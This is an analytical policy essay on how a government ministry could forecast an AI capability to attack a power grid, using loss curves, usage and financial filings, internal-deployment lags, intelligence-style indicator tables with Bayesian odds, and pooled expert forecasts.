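In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after a long stall. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing capacity kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the codename for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use its spare computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession.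 gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of the report.

If OpenAI was catching up, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than either of METR's lines. Loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the model with a loss of 0.76. If that model dates from autumn 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, and the next fall of 0.06 would take around a year and a half. The ministry would have about a year more than the steep line implies, but only half the time it needs.

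The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it consists of code. Ord says developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. If so, part of the fall in loss would reflect specialisation instead of general improvement.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be 1.01 per new token. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, according to a table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), so the improvement between the two models would be about 0.11 instead of less than 0.01. OpenAI's progress before 2026 would look less flat and the bend less sharp. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the new tokenizer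 can't have caused a fall that began two years later.

Ivanov tested Ord's objection about code in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026). He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only material that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result was much the same whichever set he used. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI may have specialised in code more than the developers of those models did.

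Catch-up probably explains much of the bend in OpenAI's curve, since it fits both the long flat stretch before 2026 and the weaker bend at Anthropic, which had no such stall. But Anthropic's loss, measured on different text and in different units, also seems to have fallen somewhat faster, so a modest acceleration across the industry is plausible too. Of the three explanations, a pure artefact is the least likely.

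Cotra and Denain say that additional data would help to interpret the curve, and Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute. A regulator with the power to ask OpenAI for more could test the explanations with these figures:

| Further figure | What it could rule out |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each model | A catch-up in scale, if compute did not jump in 2026 |
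| When OpenAI discovered the main techniques in its 2026 models | Faster research as the main cause, if most of the techniques date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Loss per character | An effect of the tokenizer, if the bend remained |
| Loss on recent text other than code | An effect of specialising in code, if the bend remained |
| Size of the test set and the margin of error | Chance, if the error was small compared with the fall |
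| Loss of the next two or three models | A one-off catch-up, if loss kept falling at the same rate |

OpenAI could supply the first five within weeks. Waiting for new models is the most convincing test of whether the trend will last, but it uses up the lead time. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. At that pace, two more models would take about a year, while OpenAI would reach 0.68 in about six months at the steep rate.

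Earlier filings would have helped more. OpenAI published the figures about nine months after loss began falling faster in February. At the faster rate, loss fell by about 0.12 over those months, twice the drop from 0.76 to 0.70. If a government had received the loss at the end of each pretraining run, it could have started asking about compute and techniques in the spring.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

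Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out the effects of reinforcement learning, which was one of Kaplan's main objections to relying on it. His examples, which oaoage tabulates, compare OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

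GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

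Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and they don't show how much progress loss misses in general. Ivanov's study gives an estimate. He fitted a formula to the 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, which predicts a model's score on the public index from its loss and its release date:

score = a − b × loss + c × years

The yearly gain among models with the same loss, c, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with public weights gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (52%) did not come from lower loss. If a developer's loss stayed flat for two years, its score could still rise by about 14 points.

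The same study also supports including loss in a forecast, since loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. That figure describes the models Ivanov used to fit the formula, so the formula may predict new models' scores less accurately. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models. Still, a ministry that received each model's loss during pretraining could use a similar formula to estimate the model's general ability before anyone tested the finished version.

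Forecasting from a bend in the loss curve alone would be risky. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss might have led a forecaster to expect general ability to start rising faster in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching bend in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index.

Three METR researchers proposed a possible reason on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many tokens of output, for example to work through a problem before answering. Progress on the second skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's progress shifted from the second skill to the first, the index could keep rising at a steady rate while the loss curve went from flat to steep. This remains a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

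Pooling data from several companies would help show whether a bend in a trend is specific to one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Because OpenAI led the field when its scores sped up, its trend looked like that of the whole industry. nostalgebraist argues that each company may have sped up only once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, multiplying the two speed-ups would greatly overstate how fast the frontier is moving. A government with loss figures from only one developer could make the same mistake.

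### How a developer could distort its loss

A developer could make its loss look worse without making its model much less capable. Larsen et al. and Ivanov both give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite. The model could still be good at writing programs or planning an attack.

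An inspector would notice that trick immediately, but there are subtler ones. A company might add training data that makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, use an unusual tokenizer, or train the model to predict several tokens at once. Kaplan warns that how training is organised and how the test is formatted can also change the figure. Some of these choices have legitimate uses, so it may be unclear whether a company is cheating.

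Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could raise its loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. In reply, Davidmanheim accepts that sabotaging loss on a particular dataset would be easy, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

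The risk that a reported loss will mislead forecasters depends on how the government uses it. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. A company close to such a limit would have a reason to make its loss look higher than it is, and a forecaster who believed the figure would expect new capabilities to arrive later than they will. If the government used the figures only for forecasting, a company would have much less reason to inflate them.

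If developers honestly observed the limit, the trend would also be harder to interpret. Kaplan expects developers to respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, so abilities would keep improving while loss stayed flat. Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods but not use them. Loss could then fall suddenly when the limit ended, as it may have at OpenAI in 2026, and a forecaster who had extended the flat line would not have predicted the drop.

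## What deployment and usage data add

Deployment figures are among the last to exist for a new model, while loss is among the first. Once people are using a model, its developer can report the number of users, how much text the model processes for them, what they pay, and how much computing power it takes to serve them. The developer can also break this use down by industry and task, and report how long its own staff used the model before the public could.

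Economists call a statistic leading if it tends to change before the event they care about, coincident if it changes at the same time, and lagging if it changes afterwards. Building permits lead construction, for example. Most deployment figures lag behind a capability's arrival:

| Figure | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Follows arrival | People need access to the model first, and then time to adopt it |
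| Text processed, in tokens | Follows | The same delays apply, and volume also changes with price |
| Use by sector and task | Follows | People settle on the tasks a model already does well |
| Revenue | Follows this model's abilities, but can lead the next model's | Customers pay for what works, and the money buys later training |
| Computing power for serving customers | Mostly follows, but can lead | Demand determines it, but the developer can switch many of the chips to research |
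| Date of first internal use | Roughly accompanies | Staff start using a model when it becomes useful to them |
| Interval from internal use to release | Follows | Nobody knows its length until the release |

Usage data is therefore late evidence that a capability exists, but much earlier evidence of its effects on work and security, because those effects spread slowly. Suppose a model released in January can find flaws in the software that controls power stations. By April the developer is blocking a growing number of accounts that ask about one manufacturer's equipment, and in October somebody attacks a grid. The April figures would come too late to forecast the capability, but they would give the energy ministry six months to protect that equipment.

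Usage data can also reveal abilities that testers missed. Customers connect models to far more tools, and try far more tasks, than any test team could. If a model works unexpectedly well with some combination of tools and tasks, officials may first learn of it from a change in usage.

### What governments can't see

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the information that becomes available after release into three categories:

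- **Model integration and usage** covers which applications and industries use a model, and how much. The companies that run models on their servers usually hold this information.
- **Application usage** covers what people do with a particular product. The product's developer usually holds it.
- **Impacts and incidents** covers harm, near-misses and wider effects on society. Outside observers are often better placed to gather this.

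OpenAI holds the first two kinds of information for ChatGPT, because it developed the model, runs it and sells the product. When another company builds a product on OpenAI's model, that company knows the users better than OpenAI does, and its customers may expect OpenAI not to look at their usage. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, there may be nobody who can report how they are used. A careful attacker has good reason to choose an open-weight model, so a low count of blocked requests at the big developers wouldn't show that the grid was safe.

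Stein and colleagues found that governments have little visibility into how different sectors use AI. They suggest asking companies how much processing they do for each industry, by standard industry code, what requests are for, how often models use tools such as web browsers, and how many requests and accounts they have blocked. They want this information mainly for managing risks. For example, a government could use the industry figures to see whether power companies are becoming dependent on AI to run the grid, which would make a failure or an attack more damaging.

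The figures on blocked accounts are harder to interpret. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse may encourage companies to detect less of it. Even when a company reports honestly, a rise in blocked accounts could mean more attackers or better detection.

### A developer's index and an official survey

The Anthropic Economic Index is a detailed public source on how people use one developer's models. Anthropic uses Claude to classify anonymised conversations. Anthropic says the January 2026 edition, which covered use in November 2025, added measures of purpose, skill, task complexity, success and how much autonomy people gave the model. The March edition used a million conversations from one week in February, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

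In the June edition, Anthropic replaced these one-week samples with continuous sampling. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A forecaster who compared a sample from that week with one from May would have seen a sharp drop in accounting work that had nothing to do with AI.

The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026.

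Other measures of AI use give very different results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of them probably used it even though their employer hadn't adopted it. Computing and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of Claude usage but 4% of American employment, so Anthropic's index gives heavy weight to programmers.

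These sources disagree mostly because they count different things. The ministry could use any of them to follow a trend if the method stayed the same, but the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and after that about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). An analyst who joined the two series would mistake the effect of the broader question for faster adoption.

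The survey does include one leading indicator, which is whether firms expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that checked those expectations. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

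That gives six months' notice of adoption but no information about what future models will be able to do. Still, the ministry could ask power companies whether they plan to let AI systems operate equipment, and so learn about a new weakness in the grid before it develops.

### When usage doubles

Usage often rises because AI gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes computing costs falling while usage rises faster, so total spending keeps growing. A forecaster therefore has to separate growth caused by lower prices from growth caused by better models.

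Suppose a developer's models process 100 trillion tokens a month, and a year later they process 200 trillion. Half the tasks were easy at the start and half were hard. The table compares two possible explanations:

| | At the start | Prices fell, ability unchanged | Ability improved, price unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 100 trillion | 200 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $10 |
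| Monthly revenue | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Share of tasks that are easy | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Success on all tasks | 60% | 75% | 60% |

If the price halved while volume doubled, the lower price could explain all the growth. But the developer may also have improved its model in the same year.

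The overall success rate is a misleading measure of model improvement because it also depends on which tasks people choose. When AI gets cheaper, people start using it for easy jobs that weren't worth paying for before, so the average rises even though the model is no better. When the model improves, people give it harder jobs, so the average stays at 60%. Success rates on tasks of the same difficulty would distinguish a cheaper model from a better one, but a developer can report them only if it also records the mix of tasks.

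Even that figure can rise without a better model. In its March edition, Anthropic found that experienced users were more likely to get a successful result. PPC Land reports that the gap between newer users and those with at least six months' experience remained after controlling for task type, model and country. Success rates could therefore rise on every kind of task as customers gain experience.

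A forecaster could check for this by following an older model that is still available. If people also became more successful with that model, better users or better software would explain part of the change.

Measures of how much work people delegate have a similar problem. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming tool, took one instruction. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models more often, but they involved more autonomy than chats even when both used the same model. If customers moved from chat to Claude Code, Anthropic would record a rise in autonomy even if its models hadn't changed.

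### What stock-market filings reveal

Two frontier developers gave investors new figures in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June and now reports every quarter. On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in these filings, which gives the companies a reason to be accurate, although the filings aren't designed to help governments forecast AI.

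Anthropic's filing does disclose research spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated third or less on serving customers. Research compute therefore cost at least $4.4 billion. At an assumed $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost only about $140 million.

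The filing also shows how Anthropic's revenue came to cover its computing costs. In the first quarter of 2025, the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue (Parekh 2026, *AI: Anthropic's S-1*). By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, and quarterly revenue had grown from $376 million to $11.6 billion. A company in that position can fund much larger projects from its own income, so fast revenue growth is some early evidence that more training will follow.

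The notice is imprecise because investors also pay for training. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The cash would cover more than three years of spending at that rate, even with no revenue.

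A developer's revenue also depends on what its rivals sell. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. So Anthropic's growth could slow because the best AI available had improved. Adding up revenue across developers would remove much of this effect.

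Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by about 75% between the second and third quarters, much faster than its revenue, if You and Parekh count this spending in the same way. A forecaster trying to anticipate the company's next large models would have learned more from the spending than from the revenue.

Contracts cover a longer period ahead than either. Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to future computing power, including about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes these sums while its customers can leave at any time, so the commitments are a firmer sign of future capacity than the revenue. If demand were lower than expected, Anthropic might even have more chips available for research.

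SpaceX's filings are less informative. The company's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion and capital spending of $16.44 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), which cites SpaceX's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Revenue had been $813 million a year earlier. But the filing doesn't identify customers' industries, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the revenue to computing leases and the purchase of the programming tool Cursor, as well as to xAI's Grok models.

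Chip leases could mislead anyone who pools data from different companies. SpaceX reportedly has deals with Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, the same money is revenue in SpaceX's accounts and a computing cost in Anthropic's, and the chips may be training Claude instead of Grok.

Spending figures also need to be converted into computing capacity. Anthropic's compute spending has grown an estimated fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI (You). If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, fourfold growth in spending would buy 5.7 times as many operations. Customers can also get more work from each operation over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer that reported only the number of chips serving customers would therefore understate how much work its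 models could do.

OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027, which would give forecasters another set of financial accounts. Google and Meta are already publicly traded, but their AI research is one part of much larger businesses.

### The gap between internal use and release

Public usage data also understates what AI can do because developers use unreleased models internally, partly to speed up AI research. The public figures are behind by the release lag, which is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release.

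Public models show the right rate of progress a few months late if the release lag stays the same, but a growing lag makes progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose developers' best internal models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, and the lag rises from two months to six over a year. The public would see only eight months of progress in that year, or about nine points, and a forecaster might conclude that progress had slowed by a third.

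To measure the lag, developers would first have to agree on what counts as internal use. A few engineers trying out a half-trained model shouldn't count. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* focuses on models that do work such as conducting AI research, generating training data and maintaining a developer's core systems. The first day of such work would be a reasonable starting point.

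The same paper proposes that developers report what share of their internal processing goes to these models, averaged over a month. They would also report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If staff quickly moved to an unreleased model, that would suggest they found it much more useful than the public one, and the benchmark scores would show where it was better.

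The average lag between internal use and public release leaves out models that haven't been released. If a developer released one model after two months of internal use and another after three, its average lag is two and a half months. That average would be the same even if the developer had been using a third model internally for nine months, and the third may be the most capable. Developers should therefore tell the ministry as soon as they start using a major model internally, so that it can notice an unusually long delay before the model is released.

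## Combining the data into a warning assessment

By now, the grid ministry could have compute figures, test scores, loss curves and usage data from five developers, each weak evidence on its own. American intelligence analysts had a similar problem in the late 1940s, when they began listing the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. An army may move ammunition to a border for an exercise, so that step alone proves little. If the army also calls up reservists and the country's leaders cancel their trips abroad, an attack becomes more likely. Analysts call this method indications and warning.

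*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is the classic account of this method. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government for about three decades, wrote it in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. The analyst states rival hypotheses, lists indicators for each and works out what is normal. The analyst then watches for departures from normal, weighs them, and reports how likely each hypothesis is.

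Analysts base indicator lists on logic, a country's known military doctrine, and its behavior in earlier crises. Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace knowledge of that past behavior. For AI, the equivalent is to take a capability that has already arrived, such as finding flaws in ordinary software, and check which figures changed beforehand.

Grabo also recommended keeping a chronology that records each event under the date it happened, even if the report came later. OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until November. An analyst who filed it under November could miss that it came before other changes that spring.

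Military warning differs from AI forecasting because an attack depends on a decision that a few people may be hiding, whereas a developer may not know what its next model will be able to do. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) names two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI: scarce, inconsistent data and the difficulty of modelling individuals' decisions. Regular filings would reduce the data problem for the grid ministry. Individuals' decisions matter less in forecasting AI capabilities, although an executive can still delay a training run.

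### An indicator table for the grid attack

The ministry could compare two hypotheses, that the capability will arrive within three years ("near") and that it will arrive later or never ("far"). Officials also need to agree on what counts as arrival. For example, they could say the capability has arrived when an AI system blacks out a realistic replica of a regional grid in eight out of ten attempts, without expert guidance.

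The table lists six indicators. The percentages are invented and give the chance of seeing each departure in the next six months under each hypothesis.

| Figures | Normal | Departure | Chance if near | Chance if far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Largest run grows fourfold a year | A developer plans a run ten times the size of its last | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Loss | Falls at its average past rate | Falls three times as fast | 45% | 15% | 3 |
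| General test scores | Best model gains 14 points a year | Best model gains 14 points in six months | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Simulated grid attack | Best model completes 4 of 20 steps | Best model completes 12 steps | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Internal use | Staff adopt a new model over months | Staff move most work to an unreleased model within weeks | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Blocked accounts | Slow growth | Accounts asking about grid equipment double | 40% | 40% | 1 |

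The ratio measures how strongly a departure favours "near" over "far". A doubling in blocked accounts is equally likely under both hypotheses here, so it should not change the forecast.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the signs:

new odds = old odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Suppose that before looking at any filings, the analysts put the chance that the capability is near at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Then they see the departures in loss, general test scores and internal use. If the three signs are independent, each triples the odds, bringing them to 27 to 9, or a probability of 75%.

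But a single cause could produce all three signs. One very successful pretraining run would lower a developer's loss, raise its test scores and lead its staff to switch models. If such a run has a 45% chance of happening when the capability is near and 15% when it is far, and the three signs always follow from it, then seeing all three is only three times as likely when the capability is near as when it is far. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

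The truth will usually be in between. Once the analysts know that loss has fallen, the jump in test scores might be only 1.5 times as likely if the capability is near as if it isn't, and the change in internal use 1.2 times as likely. The odds are then 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 to 9, a probability of 38%.

On one scale that Grabo gives for intelligence estimates, "probable" means 60% to 90% and "improbable" means 10% to 40%. The same three signs could therefore produce a headline of "probable" or "improbable", depending on a judgement about their causes that the minister might never see. A better report would give the probability, the confidence and the reason: "25%, with low confidence, because all three signs may come from one new model."

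The simulated grid attack could then resolve much of the doubt. If the new model completes 12 steps, and the successful pretraining run doesn't already explain that result, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, or from 25% to 57%. If it doesn't reach 12 steps, the probability drops from 25% to about 14%. Grabo warned that probability methods tend to neglect events that didn't happen, so the analysts should record the result either way.

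They should also agree on the ratios before the data arrive. Grabo notes that analysts may lower their estimates when the calculation gives higher odds than they are comfortable with. If they took their starting 10% from a trend in loss, they can't count the same fall in loss again as an indicator.

Researchers have tried the calculation on real crises, but only afterwards. For China's entry into the Korean War, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major intervention by mid-November 1950. Grabo thought that the analysts who had studied the evidence most closely would have put the odds as high as 5 to 1. For the Cuban missile crisis, it gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September 1962, and even odds by early October, a week before the missiles were discovered. These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the method works, because relevant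 reports are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. Grabo thought the main benefit was that analysts had to examine each piece of evidence and find out where they disagreed.

### Why developers' figures move together

Figures from different companies can share a cause too. Developers buy the same new generation of chips, read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five report faster progress in the same quarter, the ministry may have learned about one new technique rather than five separate advances. If a testing institute starts using better agent software, every company's scores could rise at once, even if no model has improved.

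Some evidence is repeated. A developer's revenue might appear in a stock-market filing, a government filing and a dozen news stories. Grabo describes analysts in a crisis struggling through reports that repeat what they received 48 hours earlier. She adds that probability calculations work only with enough separate pieces of evidence. The ministry's twenty filings may contain only four or five.

Evidence that doesn't come from developers is therefore especially valuable. A government can check a company's account of its plans against satellite images of cooling equipment at a data centre, electricity permits and job advertisements. It can also download open-weight models and test them itself. These sources can also share causes with the filings, since a bigger data centre leads to both more cooling equipment and a bigger reported training run, but a company's mistakes or omissions are much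 less likely to affect them.

Foreign intelligence can cover developers that file no disclosures. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the NSA, CIA and FBI set up a joint team on Chinese technology, with access to intercepted communications and human sources. The team's analysts would warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. Grabo points out that some of the best intelligence is months or years old when it arrives, so such warnings could reach the ministry late.

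The Cuban crisis also shows why it helps to watch from several places. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba. Western agencies noticed nothing unusual inside the Soviet Union and detected the operation only from what they saw at sea and in Cuba. A developer might similarly keep a project out of its filings but still have to buy chips and electricity.

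### How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Someone still has to choose the starting probability and the ratios. Experts are the obvious people to ask, though their record of forecasting AI is mixed and they tend to underestimate progress on tests.

In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had since been answered. Four of the 38 concerned AI. Three were about benchmarks, and one asked whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On those four, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%.

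Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat that rule either. The ministry should therefore start from the trend and ask experts to justify any departure from it.

A 2025 survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts were almost exactly right on a test of AI research skills and a test of very hard mathematics. But they expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, and the best model scored 82%. The statistical forecasts for Cybench had also been too low.

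The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every month since 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. Before the survey ended, a newly measured model had almost reached the experts' figure.

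| Forecast | Median | Outcome | Would better data have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Partly: some forecasters expected developers not to report high scores |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Partly: the starting figure was months old |
| Hard programming test, end of 2030 | 33% | 33% within months | Partly: results for individual problems would have shown more progress |
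| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably: an early result for the new model would have raised the forecast |

An up-to-date filing would have removed about 40% of the error in the median revenue forecast, if forecasters had still expected the same growth. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and their median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the true December figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of roughly $22 billion. The rest of the error came from expecting revenue to grow too slowly, which the filing wouldn't have corrected.

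The programming forecast shows the value of detailed results. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecaster who knew which problems each model had solved would have seen that existing models could together solve 20% of them.

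Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found that OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the group's forecast, but that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. A regular filing on how much AI contributes to research could have given the group a better starting point.

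### Pooling experts' judgements

The ministry should ask several experts, because the median forecast is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. An open meeting is a poor way to collect these forecasts, since senior or talkative people tend to dominate. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) avoids some of this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how experts first study the evidence and make private estimates with written reasons, then discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates privately. The organiser combines the results mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach agreement.

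Each expert gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Suppose one expert says 10% to 40%, with a best guess of 20% and 60% confidence, and another gives a range with 90% confidence. An organiser can convert both ranges to 80% confidence by scaling the distance from the best guess to each end in proportion to the change in confidence. The first expert's range becomes about 7% to 47%.

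*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) presents the protocol as a practical way to improve judgements. In the study, 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Researchers have since used the protocol to connect AI test scores with real dangers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest Cybench task that a hypothetical model could solve, and estimated the chance that criminals with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. They repeated this for harder tasks.

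The ministry could use the same approach to estimate the ratios in its indicator table, but it would need many estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 sets of estimates from each of nine experts for a single ransomware scenario with ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller pilot in 2025, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how particular test results would change their forecasts.

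Pooling forecasts shouldn't hide disagreement. If five experts put the chance that the capability is near at 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 70%, the median is 25%, but the minister should hear why one of them said 70%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Grabo warned that group methods can count the votes of people who haven't studied the evidence, and that a lone warning analyst was often more accurate than the consensus.

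The question's wording also matters. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question put to the same panel for mixing beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about the panel's accuracy, and recommends asking directly how likely the progress is. The ministry should likewise ask directly about the grid attack.

### Who should do the work

A testing institute, such as America's CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, already has much of the technical knowledge. Its staff can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test, and design new tests when old ones become too easy. But they are busiest just before a release, and could easily put off studying long-term trends.

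The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and had previously proposed at least 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per person, which would leave money for computing and outside contractors as well as salaries. Under the proposal, CAISI would report directly to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and place staff inside frontier developers. Its parent, the Commerce Department, would lead the government's work on frontier AI.

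A direct line to senior officials would help with warning, and staff inside the companies might notice changes before they appear in any filing. But those staff might become reluctant to give warnings that would harm companies they work with every day, especially since CAISI could pay those companies for security and safety research. The proposal's bigger weakness for forecasting is that it relies on developers to volunteer the most useful data. It calls for them to publish figures on how they divide their compute and how their internal models compare with public ones, but opposes requiring these disclosures.

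An intelligence agency has more experience issuing warnings and can combine filings with information from secret foreign sources. Its secrecy would reassure companies worried about leaks to competitors. But outsiders couldn't check its forecasts, and it might struggle to share classified findings with the engineers who run the grid. It would also have to compete with the developers to hire AI specialists.

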